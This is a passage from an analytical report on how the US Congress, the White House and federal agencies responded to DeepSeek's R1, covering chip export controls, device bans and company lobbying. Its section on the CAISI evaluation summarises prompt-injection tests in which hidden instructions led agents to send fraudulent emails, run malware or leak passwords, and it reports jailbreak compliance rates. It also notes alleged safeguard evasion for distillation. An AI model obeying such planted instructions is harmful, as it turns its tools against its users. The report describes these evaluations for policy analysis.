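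The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the idea behind the DeepSeek device ban to AI models from any country the United States treats as a foreign adversary. In October 2026, Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

None of these bills would have helped the investors who lost money on 27 January. Hawley's export ban would have ended Nvidia's remaining sales to China, and the Chip Security Act would make its chips more expensive to export. Legislators worried mainly about Nvidia's shareholders would probably not have proposed either. The market fall may still have made legislators worry about national decline, but it does not explain why they chose these measures.

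### What *DeepSeek Unmasked* claimed

The House Select Committee on the CCP made the most detailed case against DeepSeek. It can investigate and recommend but cannot send bills to the House floor. On 16 April 2025 it published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that described the company as a "profound threat" to national security (Claims Journal, 2025). Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, and Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, released the report together but issued separate press releases. The Republican press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), overstated the evidence in several places.

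The claim that data reaches China has the best support. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek collects users' chats, device details and typing patterns and stores them in China, where the law can compel companies to share data with the state. The committee also cited DeepSeek's link to China Mobile, which US regulators had barred from the American market in 2019. But it acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data went through that link, and it had no evidence that Chinese officials had used any of the data. Both press releases nevertheless stated that DeepSeek "covertly funnels" data to the Chinese Communist Party.

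The argument also applies only to DeepSeek's app and website, because a company that runs R1 on its own computers need not send anything to China. In a January 2026 letter, the committee cited evidence that applied to those users too (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The security firm CrowdStrike had downloaded R1 and asked it to write software. When prompts included topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the code was up to 50 per cent more likely to contain serious security flaws, though CrowdStrike could not say why.

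The committee reported that DeepSeek's chatbot changed or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive subjects in 85 per cent of cases. The figure came from a January test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. Chinese rules require AI services to follow the party line, so there is little doubt that the chatbot censors such subjects. However, the Republican press release said that "more than 85%" of DeepSeek's responses were manipulated, which wrongly implied that the figure covered all subjects. The Democratic press release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), left the figure out.

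Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this with American models after buying dozens of accounts under false names. Its main published evidence was a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and that R1's phrasing resembled that of OpenAI's models. OpenAI may well have known, since it had access to its own records, but it was also DeepSeek's closest competitor. Gizmodo pointed out this rivalry and the irony of the complaint, since OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work without permission. The committee did not publish account records that outsiders could check.

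The Democrats wrote that DeepSeek was "likely" trained on material taken unlawfully from American models, while the Republicans dropped the word "likely". Even "unlawfully" is open to question, because the rule the committee quoted comes from OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a neutral briefing for members published in July, includes both the claim and other experts' view that it would be hard to prove.

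The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were "currently" restricted from export to China, relying on a SemiAnalysis estimate of the chips DeepSeek could use. The word "currently" matters because some of those chips may have been legal to export before the rules changed.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it freely to China |
|---|---|---|
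| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not after October 2022 |

All 60,000 chips were restricted on the day the committee published its report, but half of them, the H20s, were restricted only that week, under a new licence rule. DeepSeek could have bought 50,000 of the chips lawfully before the restrictions. It could not have lawfully bought the other 10,000, which are H100s, but a private firm's estimate does not prove that DeepSeek had them.

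The committee's other evidence on chips was circumstantial. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case that news media linked to Nvidia chips and DeepSeek. Nvidia recorded a large share of its sales in Singapore but sent less than 2 per cent of its shipments there. Smuggling would produce that gap, but so would international companies that are billed in Singapore for chips shipped elsewhere.

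The committee also described DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state as significant, citing company filings, links between DeepSeek's affiliates and a state research laboratory, and DeepSeek's location in a subsidised technology district. The Congressional Research Service treated the question as unsettled, noting that some people called the company state-subsidised although High-Flyer funded it.

### Recommendations and replies

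The committee's first set of recommendations aimed to control chips and models. It asked for controls on more chips, including the H20, and more money for the Commerce Department office that enforces them. It also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, limits on remote use of American chips, location checks built into chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. To avoid surprise, the second set called for agencies to track Chinese progress, include AI in their war games and prepare contingency plans. The committee did not use Nvidia's record loss of market value to argue for any of these recommendations.

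Some of these ideas predated the report. On 10 April, six days before it came out, senators introduced a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed that bill in May 2026, but the House had not yet acted on it. The Chip Security Act came a month after the report and also proposed location checks. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi were among the act's first sponsors, so the investigation probably helped advance it.

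The committee leaders also wrote to Nvidia on 16 April, asking it to provide by 30 April a list of customers in China and certain other Asian countries who had bought particular AI chips, its communications with DeepSeek, and any contracts with restricted Chinese organisations. Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's instructions on exports "to the letter" and that its sales created American jobs and tax revenue (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). It did not address whether DeepSeek had H100s.

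Huot-Marchand also quoted two experts who thought such arguments were incomplete, although both had spoken before the report came out. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a House hearing on 8 April that American AI companies also collected people's data without explaining how they used it. The think tank CSIS had warned in March against treating DeepSeek's work as merely theft and propaganda, because the company had made real technical advances. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that DeepSeek "did not come out of nowhere".

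In his January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, Moolenaar described documents that Nvidia had handed over. They showed that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s, but Moolenaar conceded that at the time DeepSeek had looked like an ordinary civilian laboratory and was on no US blacklist. The documents he quoted also repeated DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for V3. Nvidia may have copied the number from DeepSeek, but nothing in the letter contradicts it or shows that DeepSeek had H100s. Moolenaar instead used the documents to argue that if Nvidia could not tell which Chinese customers would end up serving the military, the Commerce Department should strictly enforce its new rules on chip sales.

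### What became law

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Two sections of the act name DeepSeek.

The broader measure, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Defense Department 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and devices. It also bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the department. The ban includes AI from High-Flyer and from any company that High-Flyer funds or owns at least 20 per cent of. It covers models as well as the app, so a contractor cannot avoid it by running R1 on its own computers. The defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research, testing and critical missions.

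This section automatically bans only DeepSeek and High-Flyer. For other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the secretary is required only to "consider" issuing guidance. A Pentagon contractor could therefore still use a model from Alibaba unless the secretary or another rule prohibited it. Some summaries make the section sound tougher than it is. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes it as a ban on AI from all four countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it in much the same way.

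The other section covers the intelligence agencies. It gave the director of national intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek's app from national security systems, including those that contractors run (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*).

These provisions enacted part of Gottheimer and LaHood's proposal, for the agencies with the most secrets to protect. They probably changed little on government computers, because several agencies and the House's chief administrative officer had already banned DeepSeek from their devices by July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule for contractors mattered more, since an agency's ban on its own devices did not apply to private companies.

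### Quick bills and slow laws

Hawley introduced his bill nine days after R1's release, and Gottheimer and LaHood introduced theirs after 18. The committee published its report after 86 days. The first law came after 332 days, as two short sections of a defence bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. None of the four bills in the table had become law on its own by late November 2026. AI bills in general have fared no better. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

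The gap could be even longer for chips. Rehman quotes the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose its main requirement. If Congress passes that version in December 2026, companies may not have to comply until nearly three years after R1.

A legislator can introduce a bill in a day with little effort, so the early bills are better evidence of alarm than of a decision to act. The investigation had more lasting influence because it put scattered evidence into one official document. In October 2026, the Homeland Security Department ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek (KSL, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*). It cited the risk that sensitive data could reach the Chinese government, which was also the committee's first claim, and Moolenaar recalled his investigation when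 he welcomed the order. But security officials had worried about Chinese apps long before R1, so the department could easily have reached that view without the committee.

Congress's interest also outlasted investors' alarm. Nvidia's shares had regained their January price by June 2025, yet Congress enacted the DeepSeek bans six months later and was still negotiating over chip tracking in November 2026. That counts against the idea that legislators were reacting mainly to share prices. Some of their continued interest may have been momentum, however, since staff rarely drop a provision once it is in a popular bill. The content of the measures is harder to attribute to the market, because Congress chose to protect government data and restrict chip sales, and both aims predated DeepSeek.

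## What the White House and federal agencies did

The executive branch could act without Congress. The Commerce Department can rewrite export rules, an agency can block an app on its own devices, and the president can overrule both. Because these decisions take effect, they are better evidence than bills are of what the government was willing to do about DeepSeek. The decisions on chip exports matter most because billions of dollars of Nvidia's sales depended on them.

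### The first week

President Trump spoke about DeepSeek on the evening of 27 January, after US markets had closed, at a meeting of House Republicans near Miami. He said the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also called it good news, because American companies could adopt cheaper methods to get the same result.

The timing of Trump's speech is consistent with officials reacting to the market, but its content is less so. Investors had sold Nvidia because AI might become cheaper to build. Trump welcomed that prospect, which he probably would not have done if their losses had alarmed him. He also addressed companies rather than his own departments, and he proposed no measure. The remark shows little more than that he had heard about DeepSeek by that evening.

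On 28 January David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The same day, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, announced that the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek. The council advises the president and coordinates departments, but it cannot ban a product or write an export rule. The review therefore did not commit the government to any action, but it shows that the White House treated DeepSeek as a matter for security officials as well as economic ones.

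On 29 January Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate committee that DeepSeek had got round export rules to obtain large numbers of Nvidia chips, and that China had to stop using American tools to compete with the United States. This was the most important official statement of the week because Lutnick was about to take charge of those rules. Six months later he defended selling Nvidia chips to China.

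### What Trump had already decided

Sacks also wrote on X on 27 January that R1 proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had placed safety requirements on developers. Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to revoke the order, and he did so on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1.

On 23 January Trump signed another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made American dominance in AI official policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order came four days before the market fall, so the fall could not have prompted it. R1 probably didn't either, since the order mostly finished undoing Biden's policy.

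A less noticed trade memorandum of 20 January matters more for chips. In it, Trump told the secretaries of state and commerce to review the export controls and find loopholes that helped strategic rivals, with a report due in the spring. That report would have been due at about the same time without R1, so the review is another possible cause, besides DeepSeek, of the tighter chip rules of April 2025.

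### Bans on government devices

The Navy's email of 24 January, which repeated guidance from 2023, was the first of many restrictions. The Pentagon's information technology agency blocked DeepSeek at the end of January, after staff had used the chatbot for several days. NASA blocked it on 31 January because DeepSeek's servers were outside the United States. By mid-March, bureaus of the Commerce Department had told employees not to use it on government devices.

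State governments moved just as fast. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that governors and executive agencies led the response in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills against DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models. One state's executive order barred employees and contractors from using DeepSeek on government equipment and barred everyone from using it on the state's wireless networks.

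These bans pass the timing test, but they look more like routine data protection than moves in an AI race. The Texas ban of 31 January also covered the social network RedNote and several Chinese share-trading apps, none of which had anything to do with advanced AI. South Korea, an American ally, had no AI lead over China to defend, yet its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

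R1's quality contributed indirectly to the device bans. Officials protect devices from apps their staff might install, and millions of people installed DeepSeek's app because R1 was good and free. The app's popularity also helped unsettle investors, so the common-cause account explains the bans well. A security office would have had the same reason to block the app if Nvidia's shares had risen that week.

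### The licence requirement for the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 15 April and warned that it might have to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and commitments. Its shares fell by about 7 per cent the next day.

Reasoning models had made the H20 more valuable than its designers could have expected. To write each token, a chip must first read the model's active parameters from memory, so the speed of the memory often matters more than the speed of calculation. The H20 calculates at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory delivers 4.0 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100, and there is more of it:

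8 H20 chips × 96 gigabytes = 768 gigabytes

8 H100 chips × 80 gigabytes = 640 gigabytes

R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight H20s has just enough memory to hold the whole model, while one with eight H100s does not. In this respect, the H20, which Washington still allowed Nvidia to sell to China, was better suited to running R1 than the banned H100.

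The wording of the new rule suggests that officials understood this. According to Nvidia's filing, the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed or the speed at which it communicates with other chips. Earlier controls had concentrated on calculation speed. However, the reason the government gave Nvidia was an old concern that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

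DeepSeek probably made the H20 rule more likely, but it was not the source of the idea. Biden's officials had discussed restricting the chip before they left office, and Trump's review of export controls was under way. The relay account explains the rule poorly, since officials upset by Nvidia's loss of market value in January would not have chosen a measure that caused another loss in April.

### The withdrawal of the diffusion rule

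On 13 May the Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy them, and most of the rest faced limits on how many they could buy. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

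The withdrawal removed a barrier against Chinese companies that obtained chips or rented computing power through third countries. It did not let Nvidia sell anything new to Chinese buyers, because the controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. The same day, the department tried to replace part of that barrier with guidance on smuggling and on the use of American chips to train Chinese models. It also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law.

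Any officials who took R1 as proof that chips were leaking to China had a reason to keep the rule, or at least to have a replacement ready. Nvidia and several foreign governments had objected to the rule before R1, and neither their objections nor the department's answer had much to do with DeepSeek.

### The return of the H20 and the sale of the H200

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, told CNBC the next day that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. He also connected the decision to negotiations over rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates and which American manufacturers need for magnets. In August Trump agreed to allow the sales if Nvidia gave the government 15 per cent of the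 revenue.

On 8 December Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent paid to the United States. The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the administration had agreed to let China buy a better chip than the H100s that members of Congress accused DeepSeek of smuggling.

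In January 2026 the government made this a formal policy, under which officials review each application subject to security conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the government collects the payment as a 25 per cent tariff when chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia enter the United States on their way to China.

Officials then licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia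 H200 Exports to China*. Both the approvals and the pressure are hard to reconcile with the view that security officials used their powers to keep chips from China's AI companies.

Few of the chips arrived at first. The records list the licences as approved but not shipped, and Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). By then, China was holding back the chips with its own import rules. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The United States had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, by James's account, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

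By November the trade had stalled. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large Chinese internet companies had each received around 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue.

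The revenue is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile. If $2.4 billion paid for 600,000 chips, each one cost $4,000, far below any plausible price for an H200. Either Nvidia recorded most of the stored chips in another quarter or as sales to another place, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

Chip sales that look trivial in Nvidia's accounts can still matter for AI. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A company with 10,000 H200s has almost five times as many chips, and each is better. The administration therefore allowed some Chinese companies to buy more computing power than DeepSeek used for the training run that alarmed Washington.

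### Why officials loosened the controls

The table sets the chip decisions beside events in the trade dispute between the two countries.

| Date | Decision | Effect on chip sales | Trade dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter | Trump raises tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent the same day |
| 13 May 2025 | Diffusion rule withdrawn | Looser, mainly outside China | The two governments had announced a tariff truce the day before |
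| 14 July 2025 | H20 licences promised | Looser | Follows a deal in June that covered rare earths |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Looser | Follows Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping on 30 October |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 applications | Looser | Truce continues |

Chip policy tightened when the trade dispute got worse and loosened when it eased. Five decisions are too few to prove much, and the diffusion rule's 15 May deadline explains the timing of its withdrawal even without the truce. But the trade dispute accounts for both the tightening and the loosening, while DeepSeek's progress can explain only the tightening, because its models did not become less impressive between April and December.

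National security could still explain these decisions, because officials concerned about China disagree about what export controls achieve. Some want to deny China good chips for as long as possible. Others fear that a complete ban would push Chinese developers towards Huawei, give Huawei the money to catch up, and end American influence over the software those developers use. Lutnick argued in January 2025 for denying China the chips, and in July for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both are national security arguments, and R1 supports either, because DeepSeek built it on Nvidia chips but made it efficient partly by working around the limits on them.

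The argument from dependence is stronger for selling the H20 than the H200. Selling a rival your fourth-best chip might keep it from developing its own, but a better chip is also more useful for training competitive models. The 25 per cent payment Trump set is also odd if security was the aim, because it does nothing to stop a dangerous chip from reaching the Chinese military and is unnecessary for a harmless one.

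The conflict inside the government is clearer in its handling of DeepSeek itself. In 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The administration then held back the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to two people cited in the Reuters article *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

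The government's response to the shock therefore got as far as a recommendation. Officials who assessed security risks reviewed DeepSeek and agreed to penalise it, but leaders with other aims stopped them. The administration also held back penalties on more than 100 other companies at the same time, including the memory-chip maker CXMT, so it was protecting a general truce rather than DeepSeek in particular.

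Rivalry between companies does not explain the delay either. OpenAI would have gained if the government had cut off DeepSeek's supplies, and Nvidia would have lost little, since DeepSeek is a small customer. Nvidia's interests explain more of the H200 decision, which followed months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump ordered an AI plan in January 2025, before share prices fell, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July, one day after his deadline. The fall could therefore have influenced only the plan's contents, which officials wrote in the six months after the order.

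The passage on open-weight models is the most likely place to find DeepSeek's influence. The White House argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America needed leading open models built on American values. It proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. It left developers to decide whether to release their models' weights.

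The federal government supported open models before R1. In July 2024 the Commerce Department under Biden advised against restricting them and recommended watching for dangers instead. The plan added the claim that the United States would lose standing if the world built on another country's open models. That claim made much more sense after a Chinese company had released the most popular one. But several other Chinese companies had also released strong models by July 2025, so R1 only partly explains why the plan made it.

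The plan also included tougher measures, telling agencies to explore chips that could report their location and to close gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. The White House published these proposals nine days after Nvidia announced that H20 sales to China would resume. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between allowing H20 sales to China and trying harder to stop the smuggling of other chips.

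It also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. CAISI was also told to look for security weaknesses in foreign AI, including backdoors that an attacker could use.

### The government's test of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It tested DeepSeek's original R1, an improved version released in May, and V3.1, released in August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built.

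| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How capable are the models? | The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks |
| How much do they cost to use? | One US model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Can an attacker take over an agent? | Agents using the improved R1 were 12 times as likely as US ones to follow malicious instructions |
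| Do they refuse harmful requests? | With a common jailbreak, the improved R1 complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for US models |
| Do they repeat Chinese state positions? | DeepSeek's models gave four times as many answers that CAISI judged inaccurate and favourable to the party |

In the takeover test, CAISI gave each model an ordinary task and tools such as email, then hid an attacker's instructions in the material the model had to read. In the simulation, agents that followed these instructions sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software or gave away passwords. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's safety training. The takeover and jailbreak results are the most useful in the evaluation because they also apply to a company that downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers.

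The cost result is more surprising, because R1's low price had caused much of the alarm. CAISI compared the cost of completing a task, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token. Within eight months of R1's release, OpenAI had a model that was cheaper by this measure than DeepSeek's best. This is consistent with the commercial pressure on prices seen in OpenAI's small models, and it weakens the idea that DeepSeek had a lasting advantage.

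MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quotes the official announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's results support that claim for security and some technical work, but less well for general ability, where the gaps were smaller. The comparison also used the best of four American models on each test. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January, so many developers were willing to use a weaker model.

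CAISI's evaluation measured how the models behave, while most of the device bans came from concern about where users' data goes. The evaluation led to no immediate restriction, so in September 2025 civilian agencies could still buy DeepSeek's products unless they had bans of their own.

### The removal order

That changed on 24 July 2026, when the Homeland Security Department ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. The public learned of the order only in October, as Nagle noted in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). The department released the notice on 19 October, and the Federal Register printed it the next day as document 2026-21447. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the order.

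Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, issued the DeepSeek order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, an interagency council uses public and secret information to examine a supplier that may threaten national security, then recommends what to do. Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). Mullin reviewed the council's recommendation before issuing the order.

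The order applies to 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the departments of Justice, State and Agriculture, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It excludes the agencies' national security systems, but the defence act of December 2025 covers DeepSeek on the national security systems of the intelligence agencies. The Korea Times notes that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, although Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the same month.

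Agencies must also remove other companies' products if their makers developed them with "DeepSeek implementations". This could affect many products, because R1's licence allows anyone to build it into a product, and DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller versions of models from Meta and Alibaba. An agency that buys a customer-service tool may not know which model it uses. Removing DeepSeek's own products probably has little practical effect, since ChinaTechNews found no public sign that any federal agency was running them.

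An agency that wants to keep a product has 60 days to ask for an exception in writing. It must show a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential task, and list any other protections it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides whether to grant it. Bot Mutiny observed that the notice does not specify when the 60 days begin. If they began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public.

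Most of the department's stated reasons concerned data. Like the House committee, it warned that the Chinese authorities could obtain whatever officials or contractors typed into the app. It added that this data could reveal something useful about a government programme, and that opening an account might let DeepSeek track the user's device. It also warned that outside researchers had found critical weaknesses in the iPhone app and that the models themselves might contain malicious software.

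Only the department's last warning, which it presented as a possibility, applies to a copy of R1 that an agency runs on its own computers. The department described DeepSeek as a privately owned company, a milder description than the House committee's account of DeepSeek's ties to the state. It did not argue that DeepSeek threatened America's lead in AI, and none of its reasons depended on R1's effect on American companies or their shares.

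The order came 550 days after R1, or just over 18 months. The department could have made nearly the same case in spring 2025. The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, the House committee's April 2025 report and a February 2025 analysis of the iPhone app by the security firm NowSecure.

The delay was partly procedural. The government issued no orders under the 2018 act until September 2025, so officials had little practice in using it, and the council has to complete its review before a department can act. A wish to avoid a quarrel with Beijing may also have contributed, and might be why the department kept the order from the public for 87 days. Nobody in the government has said so, but the administration was holding back from using the Entity List, and a ban on the government's own purchases was much less provocative than a blacklist.

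On 8 September 2026, while the order was still unpublished, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a more serious accusation. They said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Sacks had made the same charge against DeepSeek 19 months earlier, on the day after the market fall. The agencies' advisory described what companies should watch for but imposed no penalties.

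## How companies shaped the government response

Officials got much of what they knew about DeepSeek from American companies. The House committee's accusation of distillation relied mainly on a statement from OpenAI, and its count of DeepSeek's chips came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Companies also advised officials on how to respond to DeepSeek, usually citing national security. Commercial and state influence are hard to separate here, because a company may ask for the same policy whether it wants protection from a rival or fears for its country.

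### Amodei's case for export controls

Anthropic's chief executive published the most detailed of these arguments within two days of the market fall. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, reasoned in five steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls steadily, perhaps to a quarter each year.
2. DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on that trend, so it was not a breakthrough.
3. Companies spend their savings on training better models, so total spending keeps rising.
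4. Chips will therefore still decide who leads. AI that is smarter than almost all humans will need millions of them, probably in 2026 or 2027.
5. Only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of chips, so the controls matter even more than they did before R1.

The rate of decline in the first step was Amodei's guess. In 2020 his team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year, a narrower measure that ignored better hardware. The choice of rate affects whether V3 was on trend. Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and allowed a further factor of two because V3 was the weaker model. Over a full year, the two rates predict that V3 should have been cheaper by these factors:

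4 × 2 = 8

1.68 × 2 ≈ 3.4

If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure assumed here for illustration, then V3, at a reported $5.6 million, was 5.4 times cheaper. That is a smaller drop in cost than expected at Amodei's rate, but a larger one than expected at the older rate.

The result also depends on which American company one compares with DeepSeek. Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released five months before V3. A fourfold annual decline would mean a reduction by a factor of about 1.8 over five months. DeepSeek was therefore far ahead of Meta, even if it was level with Anthropic, whose exact costs nobody outside the company can check.

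Amodei's claim that companies spend their savings has held up best. Taboga found that demand for AI chips did not decline in the 18 months after R1. Companies bought many of those chips to serve customers, rather than to train larger models as Amodei described. This makes little difference to the case for export controls, since both uses need chips.

It is less clear that chips decide who leads. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that China could steal the first extremely capable models almost as soon as they existed, but conceded that it might then lack the chips to run them widely. Moonshot AI had a similar experience with Kimi K3 in July 2026, although it did not need to steal the model. According to Taboga, K3 ranked third on a broad index of model ability after nearly four years of export controls, but Moonshot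 had to stop taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all. The controls seem to have limited how many people Moonshot could serve more than how good its model was. Amodei was writing about much more powerful systems, though, so K3 doesn't settle whether chips decide who leads.

Amodei's conclusion that export controls had become more important is in some tension with his claim that V3 was an expected point on a known trend. An expected result should not have made the controls more important than they had been a week earlier. He answered that, for the first time, the company demonstrating the expected savings was Chinese. If Chinese engineers are as good as American ones, chips are one of the few advantages the United States has left. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what R1 revealed about Chinese engineers rather than on the trend in costs.

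Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. Amodei had already argued that DeepSeek was not much more constrained by its chip supply than its American rivals, estimating that the leading US companies had only two to three times as many chips. DeepSeek's engineers did design their training methods around the H800's slow connections, so the controls had some effect on what they invented. It is impossible to know whether they would have invented something equally useful with better chips.

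### Nvidia's case against them

Nvidia also invoked American leadership, but to argue for selling more chips to China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia also had reason to share some officials' worry that a ban would strengthen Huawei, because a stronger Huawei could eventually compete with it in other countries too.

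Amodei thought this danger was remote. He quoted an article he had written with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, which said that Huawei's best chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them. If so, a ban would leave Chinese companies short of computing power for years, even if it increased Huawei's sales.

Later events weaken part of Nvidia's argument. When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted imports, so American rules were not the only thing keeping Nvidia out of China. Nvidia could reply that years of American controls had led Beijing to avoid depending on American chips. That is plausible but hard to test, because China had been trying to build its own chip industry since well before 2022.

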